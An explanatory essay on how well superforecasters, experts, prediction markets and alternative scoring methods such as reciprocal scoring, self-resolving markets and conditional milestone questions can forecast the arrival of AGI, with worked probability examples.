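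Trusting experts over superforecasters also doesn't always mean expecting AGI sooner. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an advanced AI system that could pass a long Turing test and several other tests, while experts gave 2046. The order was reversed in LEAP's 2026 survey, where the superforecasters' median for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The definitions and participants differed, so these figures don't measure how far either group moved.

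Superforecasters also seem to have changed their minds more than experts. LEAP asked twice how important AI would be by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, over nine months, the average among superforecasters who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. This closed about half the gap between the two groups.

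In February 2026, superforecasters also expected AI to overtake top human forecasters on the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes a short summary of these forecasts for omitting much of what the superforecasters had said about them.

A reader who in 2023 followed whichever group had done better on AI would have chosen the experts and got an earlier AGI date. The same choice in 2026 gives a slightly later date. Superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes, in which case their poor record from 2022 is weaker evidence about their current views.

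Knowing exactly how fast AI will improve would settle only part of the disagreement about its long-run effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for economic forecasts under each. This let them separate disagreement about the pace of AI from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was about what capable AI would do to the economy.

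For example, two economists might both give rapid progress a 20% chance. If one expects yearly growth of 3% in that case and the other expects 8%, their overall growth forecasts differ by one percentage point, even if they agree about everything else. No benchmark result can settle that disagreement. The study covers growth and employment rather than the date of AGI, but definitions of AGI that depend on replacing human workers raise the same problem.

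Scenario questions can also be hard to score. According to LEAP's first report, experts gave a slow-progress scenario a 28% chance. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that 28% was only the chance panelists gave that this scenario would match reality better than the other two. The institute agreed to correct the wording. The best match of the three may still be a poor one, so it may be unclear even in 2030 who was right.

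### What a correlation near zero can show

Even if better forecasters tend to expect AGI sooner, the correlation in a study could be close to zero for several reasons.

One limitation is the small number of participants. With 169 people, chance alone can easily move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction. Fewer than 50 people answered the XPT's question on Bostrom and AGI, so the margin there is about 0.3. In a group that small, a moderate relationship between accuracy and AGI forecasts could go unnoticed.

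The number of questions matters too, because a score on a few questions is partly luck. Luck makes the correlation between scores and AGI views weaker than the true correlation between skill and AGI views. The true correlation is multiplied by the square root of the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. If that share is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.25, which can't be reliably distinguished from zero with 50 people.

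Questions whose outcomes move together make this worse. Four benchmark questions may provide little more evidence than one if the same advance in language models raises all the scores. Someone who happened to guess right about that advance will do well on all four, and it will look like skill. This can create a false correlation as easily as hide a real one. If AI progress is surprisingly fast, people with short timelines will tend to get better forecasting scores that year even if they are no more skilled than anyone else.

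The XPT's participants also varied little in skill, and nearly all were much more accurate than the public. If the correlation between skill and some view of AGI is 0.4 in the whole population, it falls to about 0.2 among people whose skill varies only half as much. The XPT might therefore fail to distinguish good forecasters from very good ones, even if accuracy is a useful guide when choosing between experts and the public. This matters less for anyone deciding which of two superforecasters to believe, since both are within that narrow range.

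Short-range questions may also be a poor way to distinguish between people who disagree about the distant future. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. If two people make nearly the same one-year forecasts, they will get nearly the same scores, whichever of them is right about 2100. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to find out soon whether they are wrong. In four months of discussion, neither side changed the other's views much.

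Finally, these studies compare short-range accuracy with beliefs, not with long-range accuracy. Suppose good forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2040 at either 50% or 70%, while bad ones say either 20% or 100%. Both groups average 60%, so skill is unrelated to how likely people think AGI is. But if AGI arrives by 2040, the good forecasters will average a Brier score of 0.17 and the bad ones 0.32. If it doesn't, they will average 0.37 and 0.52. The good forecasters do better either way because they avoid extreme answers.

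The near-zero correlations in the XPT are evidence against using short-range records to decide whose view of the future to believe. They are much weaker evidence that good short-range forecasters will be no more accurate than others over ten years.

The XPT results still limit how strong the relationship between short-range accuracy and forecasts of long-run risk can be. If nearly all 169 participants answered and half of the variation in their scores over the 38 questions reflects lasting skill, a true correlation above about 0.2 would be surprising. The tournament provides no support for the claim that the best forecasters are clearly more or less worried about the long run.

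A more direct test will be possible after 2030, when the next set of XPT questions resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare each person's accuracy on the short-range questions with their accuracy on questions five to eight years ahead. The set includes the question on Bostrom and AGI, and others on the date of advanced AI, employment in rich countries and spending on computer research.

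### Does forecasting skill carry over to other subjects?

The XPT provides good evidence that forecasting skill carries over between subjects. Superforecasters had earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, yet they matched specialists on subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture, and both groups easily beat the educated public. Some of the gap may reflect effort, since XPT participants had months to research and discuss their answers. But the superforecasters' performance would be hard to explain if their skill were limited to geopolitics.

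This does not mean that general skill is better than expertise. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found it unclear whether generalists outperform specialists in a well-defined field, though its authors believe that some people are much better forecasters than most. In Tetlock's early studies, experts did about as well outside their own fields as within them, which suggests that accuracy depends less on specialist knowledge than one might expect.

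More recent results show that skill can last. Metaculus picks professional forecasters, its "Pros", for their records and regularly compares them with AI forecasting programs. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the Pros beat the programs in four consecutive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though in one quarter the lead was small enough to be due to chance. If the Pros' earlier records had been due to luck, their performance should have fallen back. However, a comparison with programs doesn't show how far the Pros were ahead of ordinary human users.

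All of this evidence concerns questions that resolve within about three years. Hadshar warns that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' advantage extends to technical subjects like AI, to long horizons or to unprecedented events. A question about AGI in 2050 involves all three.

The results on AI suggest why general skill might not be enough. Skilled forecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened and assume that most things will change slowly. This worked well across the 38 XPT questions, which is also why the two simple rules were so hard to beat, but it probably contributed to the superforecasters' low probabilities on the four AI questions. The same habit would make a forecaster cautious about predicting AGI by any particular date, and that caution could be wise or badly mistaken.

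For someone who wants a single estimate, combining forecasts has so far helped more than choosing the right group. The median of the XPT participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain more than five times as large as the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. A median of AGI forecasts should also be safer than any one person's opinion, however good that person's record is. But averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person, so the median was also too low in 2022, when almost everyone underestimated AI.

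## What can stand in for feedback before an AGI contract resolves?

When a question about next year's benchmark scores resolves, forecasters find out how far off they were and can look for the reason. If they bet, the losers' money goes to the winners, who then have more to bet and can move the next price further. Outsiders also get another outcome to check against the price. The fourth premise of the argument against carry-over is that long-dated AGI contracts provide none of this feedback for years.

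Forecasters need a lot of feedback, because a few good results may be luck. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, it takes about 100 different questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and the project needed nine months to collect enough results. Few long-range questions on any subject have resolved, and there will not be 100 resolved ones about AGI alone.

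AGI contracts will also provide little independent evidence when they do resolve. If ten contracts on different sites have similar deadlines and definitions, and the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.9, the usual formula for correlated data gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9), so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent contracts.

Feedback on short-range questions may even leave forecasters with the wrong habits for long-range ones. Sempere warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that expecting slow change may work well over months but badly over a decade.

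### Deadlines that pass without AGI

Kalshi's ladders give traders some results early. If OpenAI doesn't announce AGI by the end of 2026, the first contract on the OpenAI ladder will resolve No, and its Yes buyers will lose their money.

The remaining prices should then fall even if traders learn nothing else. The April prices of 15%, 26% and 44% imply an 11% chance of an announcement during 2027 and an 85% chance of none before then, so the 2028 contract should drop from 26% to 11/85, or about 13%, and the 2030 contract from 44% to about 34%. These falls would not show that the April prices were too high, because the April prices already implied them.

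A single No resolution is weak evidence about who is right. Suppose a reader gives equal odds to a short-timelines view, which gave the first contract a 25% chance of resolving Yes, and a long-timelines view, which gave it 5%. A No multiplies the odds in favor of the long view by 95/75, or about 1.27, which raises the reader's confidence in it from 50% to 56%. A Yes would have multiplied the odds in favor of the short view by five.

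Several years without an announcement are also weak evidence about how likely one is each year. Four such years in a row would happen about 66% of the time if the chance of an announcement were 10% a year, and about 89% of the time if it were 3%. Four Nos would therefore favor the lower figure by only 1.35 to 1.

Money also moves slowly between traders. Suppose one trader spends a tenth of their current budget on Yes at 10 cents every year, and another does the same on No at 90 cents. After four years without an announcement, the Yes buyer has lost 34% of their original budget, while the No buyer has gained less than 5%. If 10% was the right price each year, the Yes buyer had a 66% chance of losing this money despite paying a fair price.

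Sempere describes an extreme version of this problem. If a worldwide catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the average wait for one is 50 years. Until it happens, people who say roughly 0% have better records than people who correctly say 2%. Similarly, until the year AGI arrives, a ladder favors anyone who always bets against it.

A Yes/No result also hides near misses. If OpenAI makes no qualifying announcement before 2027, the contract will resolve No, just as it would have if the company had never spoken of an "AGI era" in September. A trader who followed that episode learned more about OpenAI's willingness to use the term than the contract's outcome can show.

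### Do prices drift in a predictable direction?

Predictable price movement is one kind of error that anyone can check for before a contract resolves. If a probability reflects everything traders know, nobody should be able to predict whether it will rise or fall on average. Traders who are sure that a 40-cent contract will cost 50 cents next month should buy it now, which would push the price up. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is.

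A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* proves that a sound probability is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its current value, but that its log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, generally are not. For example, a forecast of 80% that is equally likely to move to 70% or 90% has no drift, yet its average log-odds rise from 1.39 to 1.52. A researcher who tested log-odds could therefore conclude that the probability drifts when it doesn't.

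To run the test, a researcher would record the prices of many contracts each month and check whether anything known at the time predicts the next price change. Traders are reacting too slowly to news if rises tend to be followed by more rises, and overreacting if rises tend to be followed by falls.

Price changes in AGI contracts need careful interpretation because the prices should fall in most years. Suppose a contract with four years left trades at 40%, and the chance of AGI is the same every year, about 12%. After a year, the price should be about 32% if AGI hasn't arrived and 100% if it has. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average 40%, so the expected price change is zero. But a researcher who looked only at contracts that were still open would see nothing but falling prices and might wrongly conclude that traders were too optimistic.

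Median arrival dates are misleading for the same reason. With a constant 12% chance each year, the median is always about 5.4 years away, so it moves a year later for every year that passes without AGI. A sound forecast can therefore produce the receding AGI dates that people sometimes mock. A fairer test on Metaculus would track the probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2035.

A related test compares how much a price moves with how much traders have learned. For a sound forecast of *p*, the squared changes between now and resolution should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 0.24 for a 40% forecast. If the price moved up or down by 10 points every month for four years, the total would be 48 × 0.01 = 0.48, twice the expected amount. One contract could exceed the average by chance, but the same result across many unrelated contracts would suggest that traders overreact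 to headlines.

A contract can pass these tests simply because nobody trades it. A price that stays at 45 cents for two years has no drift, even if the true chance is 5%. A contract can also fail for reasons unrelated to AGI. For example, the distortion from tying up money shrinks predictably as the deadline approaches, which moves the price. On Metaculus, a median can move because new people have joined, even if nobody has changed their mind. AGI contracts also respond to the same news, so a hundred of them would not provide a hundred independent tests.

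### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a target they can check at once. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing people with good records into separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

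Forecasters rewarded for matching each other can win with any answer they all expect. In the paper's example, three people predict how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and get a prize only if their answers match. They could all research carefully and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all do nothing and say zero. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The paper shows that the low-effort outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one participant will research carefully whatever the others do, and that careful researchers would reach the same answer.

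That second condition is hard to meet for AGI, because people who have studied it carefully disagree by decades. The Metaculus median is also an obvious answer to copy, so two teams that never communicate could both submit it and collect nearly full prizes with little effort.

Forecasters may also leave out information that only they have. A forecaster who has read an obscure but important article has no reason to use it if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. The paper's remedy is large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams wouldn't help with a confidential result from an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

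In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on ten questions about Covid-19, the weather, the stock market and other subjects that all resolved within four weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for being close to the outcome, another for being close to a superforecaster panel's forecasts, and the third by lottery. The table shows each group's median error relative to the lottery group's average, measured in standard deviations. More negative numbers are better.

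| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error over full range of estimates | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters, scored on outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring on outcomes for best guesses, but it did slightly worse across the full range of low, best and high estimates (p = 0.03). Both methods clearly beat the lottery.

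However, the reciprocal group was trying to predict the forecasts of a more skilled panel, whose members were themselves competing to predict actual outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, argues that this gave the group a stronger incentive to be truthful than predicting its equals would have. Nobody can assemble a similar panel for AGI in 2045, because its members would have to wait nearly two decades for their own scores.

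A second study came closer to the conditions of an AGI forecast. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19, and won prizes for matching the other team's median. The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

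The teams also forecast total deaths, which can be checked against the actual figures. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but 317,000 died in the first nine months alone. Reciprocal scoring may not have caused the error, since many people misjudged the pandemic at the time. But the forecasters were getting feedback on how well they matched each other, which could not have shown them that both teams were far too low. Two teams that agreed closely on a date for AGI could be making the same kind of shared mistake.

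### Does skill at predicting others say anything about AI?

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on digital minds (computer systems with experiences of their own), reports that accuracy on two questions about other participants' answers was unrelated to most of what participants believed. However, better predictors expected the total capacity for welfare of digital minds to grow faster. Prediction accuracy had a correlation of −0.37 (p = 0.009) with the number of years participants expected it to take for that capacity to match that of a trillion humans. The median estimate among the most accurate quarter was nine years.

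Each score is based on only two questions and was correlated with every other item in the survey, so some apparently significant results are likely to be flukes. The survey also warns that this kind of accuracy may be weak evidence of whether someone's own views are right. As in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people with typical opinions may find it easier to guess what others think.

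Comparing forecasters with one another may still help identify skill sooner. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes work by Atanasov and colleagues, who scored forecasts on resolved questions against the outcomes and forecasts on open questions against a stand-in. In data from two tournaments, this combined score predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than their past record did. The advantage was largest when few questions had resolved, as with AGI. But the stand-in scores alone predicted accuracy very well in one data set and barely at all in the other, and the review found no explanation for the difference.

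Quick feedback might also keep people working on a question that won't resolve for years. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, had 891 online workers forecast 18 events over seven days. Some were paid only for accuracy at the end of the week. Others also received daily bonuses, or a daily rank, based on how well their answers fitted with other people's. The bonuses made people return more often and revise their forecasts more. The ranks didn't have this effect overall, although the most active users who received them did revise more.

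Workers' forecasts were generally most accurate when they were paid for outcomes alone, or paid for outcomes and also shown a daily rank. The researchers conjectured that the version with ranks would do better on longer questions, but a seven-day experiment cannot show this. According to the 2024 review, the average error in every group was worse than random guessing would have produced, so the workers may have had no useful knowledge for better incentives to bring out.

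In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a more informative test called shadowing. Each time forecasters answer a question that will take years to resolve, they also predict another team's answer. Researchers can then see how quickly each kind of forecast loses accuracy as the horizon grows. The three expected predictions of other people's answers to lose accuracy more slowly, because forecasters who know someone will check their work soon should be more careful. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew how fast the link with real outcomes would weaken.

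### Markets that settle on a later forecast

A market could use the same idea to pay traders early. Sempere mentions asking what another group will predict in a year's time. For example, a contract could pay according to the probability that Metaculus gives on 1 December 2027 to AGI arriving by 2035. Traders' money would be tied up for less than a year. But if the Metaculus forecast is sound, the best estimate of next year's forecast is the current one. Traders could profit only by spotting drift in the forecast or by getting news first, and neither requires a better view of AGI than the one Metaculus publishes.

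*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that needs no outside forecast. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The last few participants receive a flat fee, and everyone else's pay depends on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one. For example, if the chance of closing is 1% and the last ten participants receive the flat fee, 90 people compete on average.

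Suppose the forecast stands at 40% and a participant moves it to 60%. The payment rule scores a forecast *q* as *r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*), where *r* is the final forecast, and pays the participant their score minus the previous person's. The participant earns 0.16 units if the market closes at 70%, loses 0.16 if it closes at 30%, and receives nothing if it closes at 50%, halfway between the two forecasts.

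The final forecast can stand in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen many other people's information. One participant can't easily mislead someone who has since heard from dozens of others. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest and there are enough later forecasts, honesty is the best strategy. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so everyone earns only the flat fees.

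The proof assumes that participants are perfectly rational, start from the same prior beliefs and each receive evidence that would be independent of the others' evidence once the true answer was known. AGI forecasters satisfy none of these conditions well. They start from very different assumptions about what intelligence requires, and most of them read the same announcements and benchmark results. If they share a mistake, the last person will probably share it too.

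The last forecaster may also want to influence the published number. If one participant in ten is trying to promote a company's prospects, the chance that one of them sets the final forecast is about one in ten. Averaging several late forecasts, as Srinivasan and colleagues recommend, would reduce the effect of any single forecast.

The classic warning about such markets comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to people guessing which faces in a newspaper beauty contest other entrants will find prettiest. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, replied that traders would tend to take the question at face value and bet on what they think will happen, because the question is the only thing they can all be sure they have in common. Stock investors often behave this way, looking at a company's profits even though their gains depend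 on what other investors will pay.

Their own experiment had only six participants, too few for statistical conclusions. *Self-resolving Information Markets*, by Ahlstrom-Vij, reports a larger experiment in which markets settled by their own prices were practically as accurate as ordinary ones. Each participant saw separate draws from an urn and had to estimate its share of black balls. Very few of them passed a test of whether they understood the rules, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, so many may have thought they were trading in an ordinary market. The review also describes an earlier experiment with 78 people, in which self-settling markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one and no better than chance on Yes/No questions.

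An urn is also an unusually favorable case, because it has a definite composition and every draw provides new evidence about it. If traders in an AGI market had as little evidence as the 78 people seem to have had, settling the market early would mostly reward them for predicting one another's guesses.

Another option is to settle the public's contracts on prices from a separate market of experts. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams attribute this idea to Graefe and Weinhardt, but object that it requires knowing who the experts are, when finding that out is one of the main reasons to run a market. Track records on short-range questions have so far done little to identify the experts on AGI.

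### Linking a one-year milestone to AGI

A conditional question asks for the probability of AGI if some earlier event happens, and again if it doesn't. This lets forecasters commit in advance to how next year's results should change their forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock illustrate this with a tree of linked questions. In their made-up numbers, there is a 50% chance that AI will score above 70% on the APPS programming benchmark by 2030. The chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if it does and 10% if it doesn't.

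To be consistent, the forecasters must put the overall chance of such growth at 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 10%, or 27.5%. When the APPS question resolves, their growth forecast should move to 45% or 10%, apart from the effect of other news. If it stays near 27.5%, they either didn't mean their earlier answers or have changed their minds about the link. This check is available long before 2045, but it only tests consistency, and forecasters can be consistent and still be wrong about what AI will do to the economy.

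The proposal selects milestones using an Evidence Ratio, which is the difference between the average forecasts in the two cases divided by the average standard deviation within each case, a measure of how much forecasters disagree. If the averages are 45% and 10% and both standard deviations are 10 points, the ratio is 3.5. For a question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, the ratio would be close to zero, because the result isn't evidence about economic growth.

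A high ratio shows that forecasters think a milestone matters and agree on why, but their shared reasoning can be wrong. The ratio also doesn't account for how likely the milestone is. The proposal's example is a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise the risk of human extinction but is so unlikely that people would rarely learn anything from asking about it. Milestones can also become too likely to be useful. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a modest score on a programming benchmark no longer separates people who expect AGI soon from people who don't.

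Conditional contracts on an exchange could provide less feedback than expected. As Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams explain, the exchange cancels all trades and returns the stakes if the condition isn't met. Consider a contract on AGI before 2031 that applies only if AI companies' revenue doubles in 2027. If revenue falls short, traders get their money back after a year but never find out whether they were right. If it doubles, they hold an ordinary AGI contract with three years left.

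Readers can also mistake a conditional forecast for a causal claim. Deaths might be higher in places with a mask mandate because governments impose mandates when many people are dying, even if masks save lives. This mistake matters for someone choosing a policy, but much less for someone who only wants to know when AGI will arrive, because high revenue can be a useful sign of AGI even if it does nothing to bring AGI closer.

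Choice-matching also uses near-term questions to reward honest long-range answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* gives the example of asking what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100, and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Each person's reward depends partly on their own accuracy about 2030 and partly on the accuracy of others who gave a similar answer about 2100. If a fusion skeptic pretended to be an optimist, part of their reward would therefore depend on people they expect to be wrong about 2030.

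This method works only if people agree on how the two questions are related. A study in Warsaw linked how much residents would pay for solar panels with how much they would give to reforestation. In a survey, only 54% of participants thought that people who would pay more for one would also give more to the other, while 25% thought they would give less. The method would also be weak for AGI if the near-term question were about a benchmark. In the AI Digest survey, people with short and long timelines scored almost equally well on benchmark questions, so someone who joined the wrong group would have done almost as well.

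### How much can milestones teach?

A reader can learn from milestones without any special market by comparing how likely they are under different views. Suppose the reader is evenly split between a short-timelines view, under which each of ten one-year milestones has a 60% chance, and a long-timelines view, under which each has a 50% chance. If the milestones are independent, each one that AI reaches multiplies the odds in favor of the short view by 60/50, or 1.2. If AI reaches all ten, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the reader's confidence in the short view rises from 50% to 86%.

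But one advance in language models can raise scores on all ten at once. If the ten results carry only as much information as two independent ones, the factor is 1.2², or 1.44, and confidence in the short view rises to just 59%. Suppose AGI before 2031 has a 70% chance under the short view and a 10% chance under the long view. The reader's estimate for AGI by then would start at 40% and rise to about 62% if the ten results were independent, but only to about 45% if they carried as much information as two.

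Ten successes out of ten would also be surprising under either view. If the short view is right, we should expect about six successes and four failures. Each failure multiplies the odds in favor of the short view by 40/50, or 0.8, so the combined factor is 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22. A typical year of ten independent milestones would therefore raise confidence in a correct short view from 50% to only 55%.

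The size of the near-term disagreement between the two views matters much more. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger disagreement. The last column gives the number of independent milestones, whether met or missed, that it would typically take to reach odds of 10 to 1 if the short view is right.

| Chance of each milestone (short view, long view) | Confidence after ten independent successes | Confidence if the ten are worth two | Milestones needed for 10 to 1 |
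|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, 50% | 60% | 52% | about 2,900 |
| 60%, 50% | 86% | 59% | about 115 |
| 70%, 40% | 99.6% | 75% | about 13 |

A single good set of questions could nearly settle a 30-point disagreement within a year or two, but no realistic number of questions would be enough for a 2-point disagreement.

People who disagree about AGI could improve on this by choosing the milestones together. Each side would list possible outcomes for the coming year, both would write down a probability for every outcome, and they would keep only those on which they were far apart. If they find none, next year's results will give neither side much reason to change its mind about AGI.
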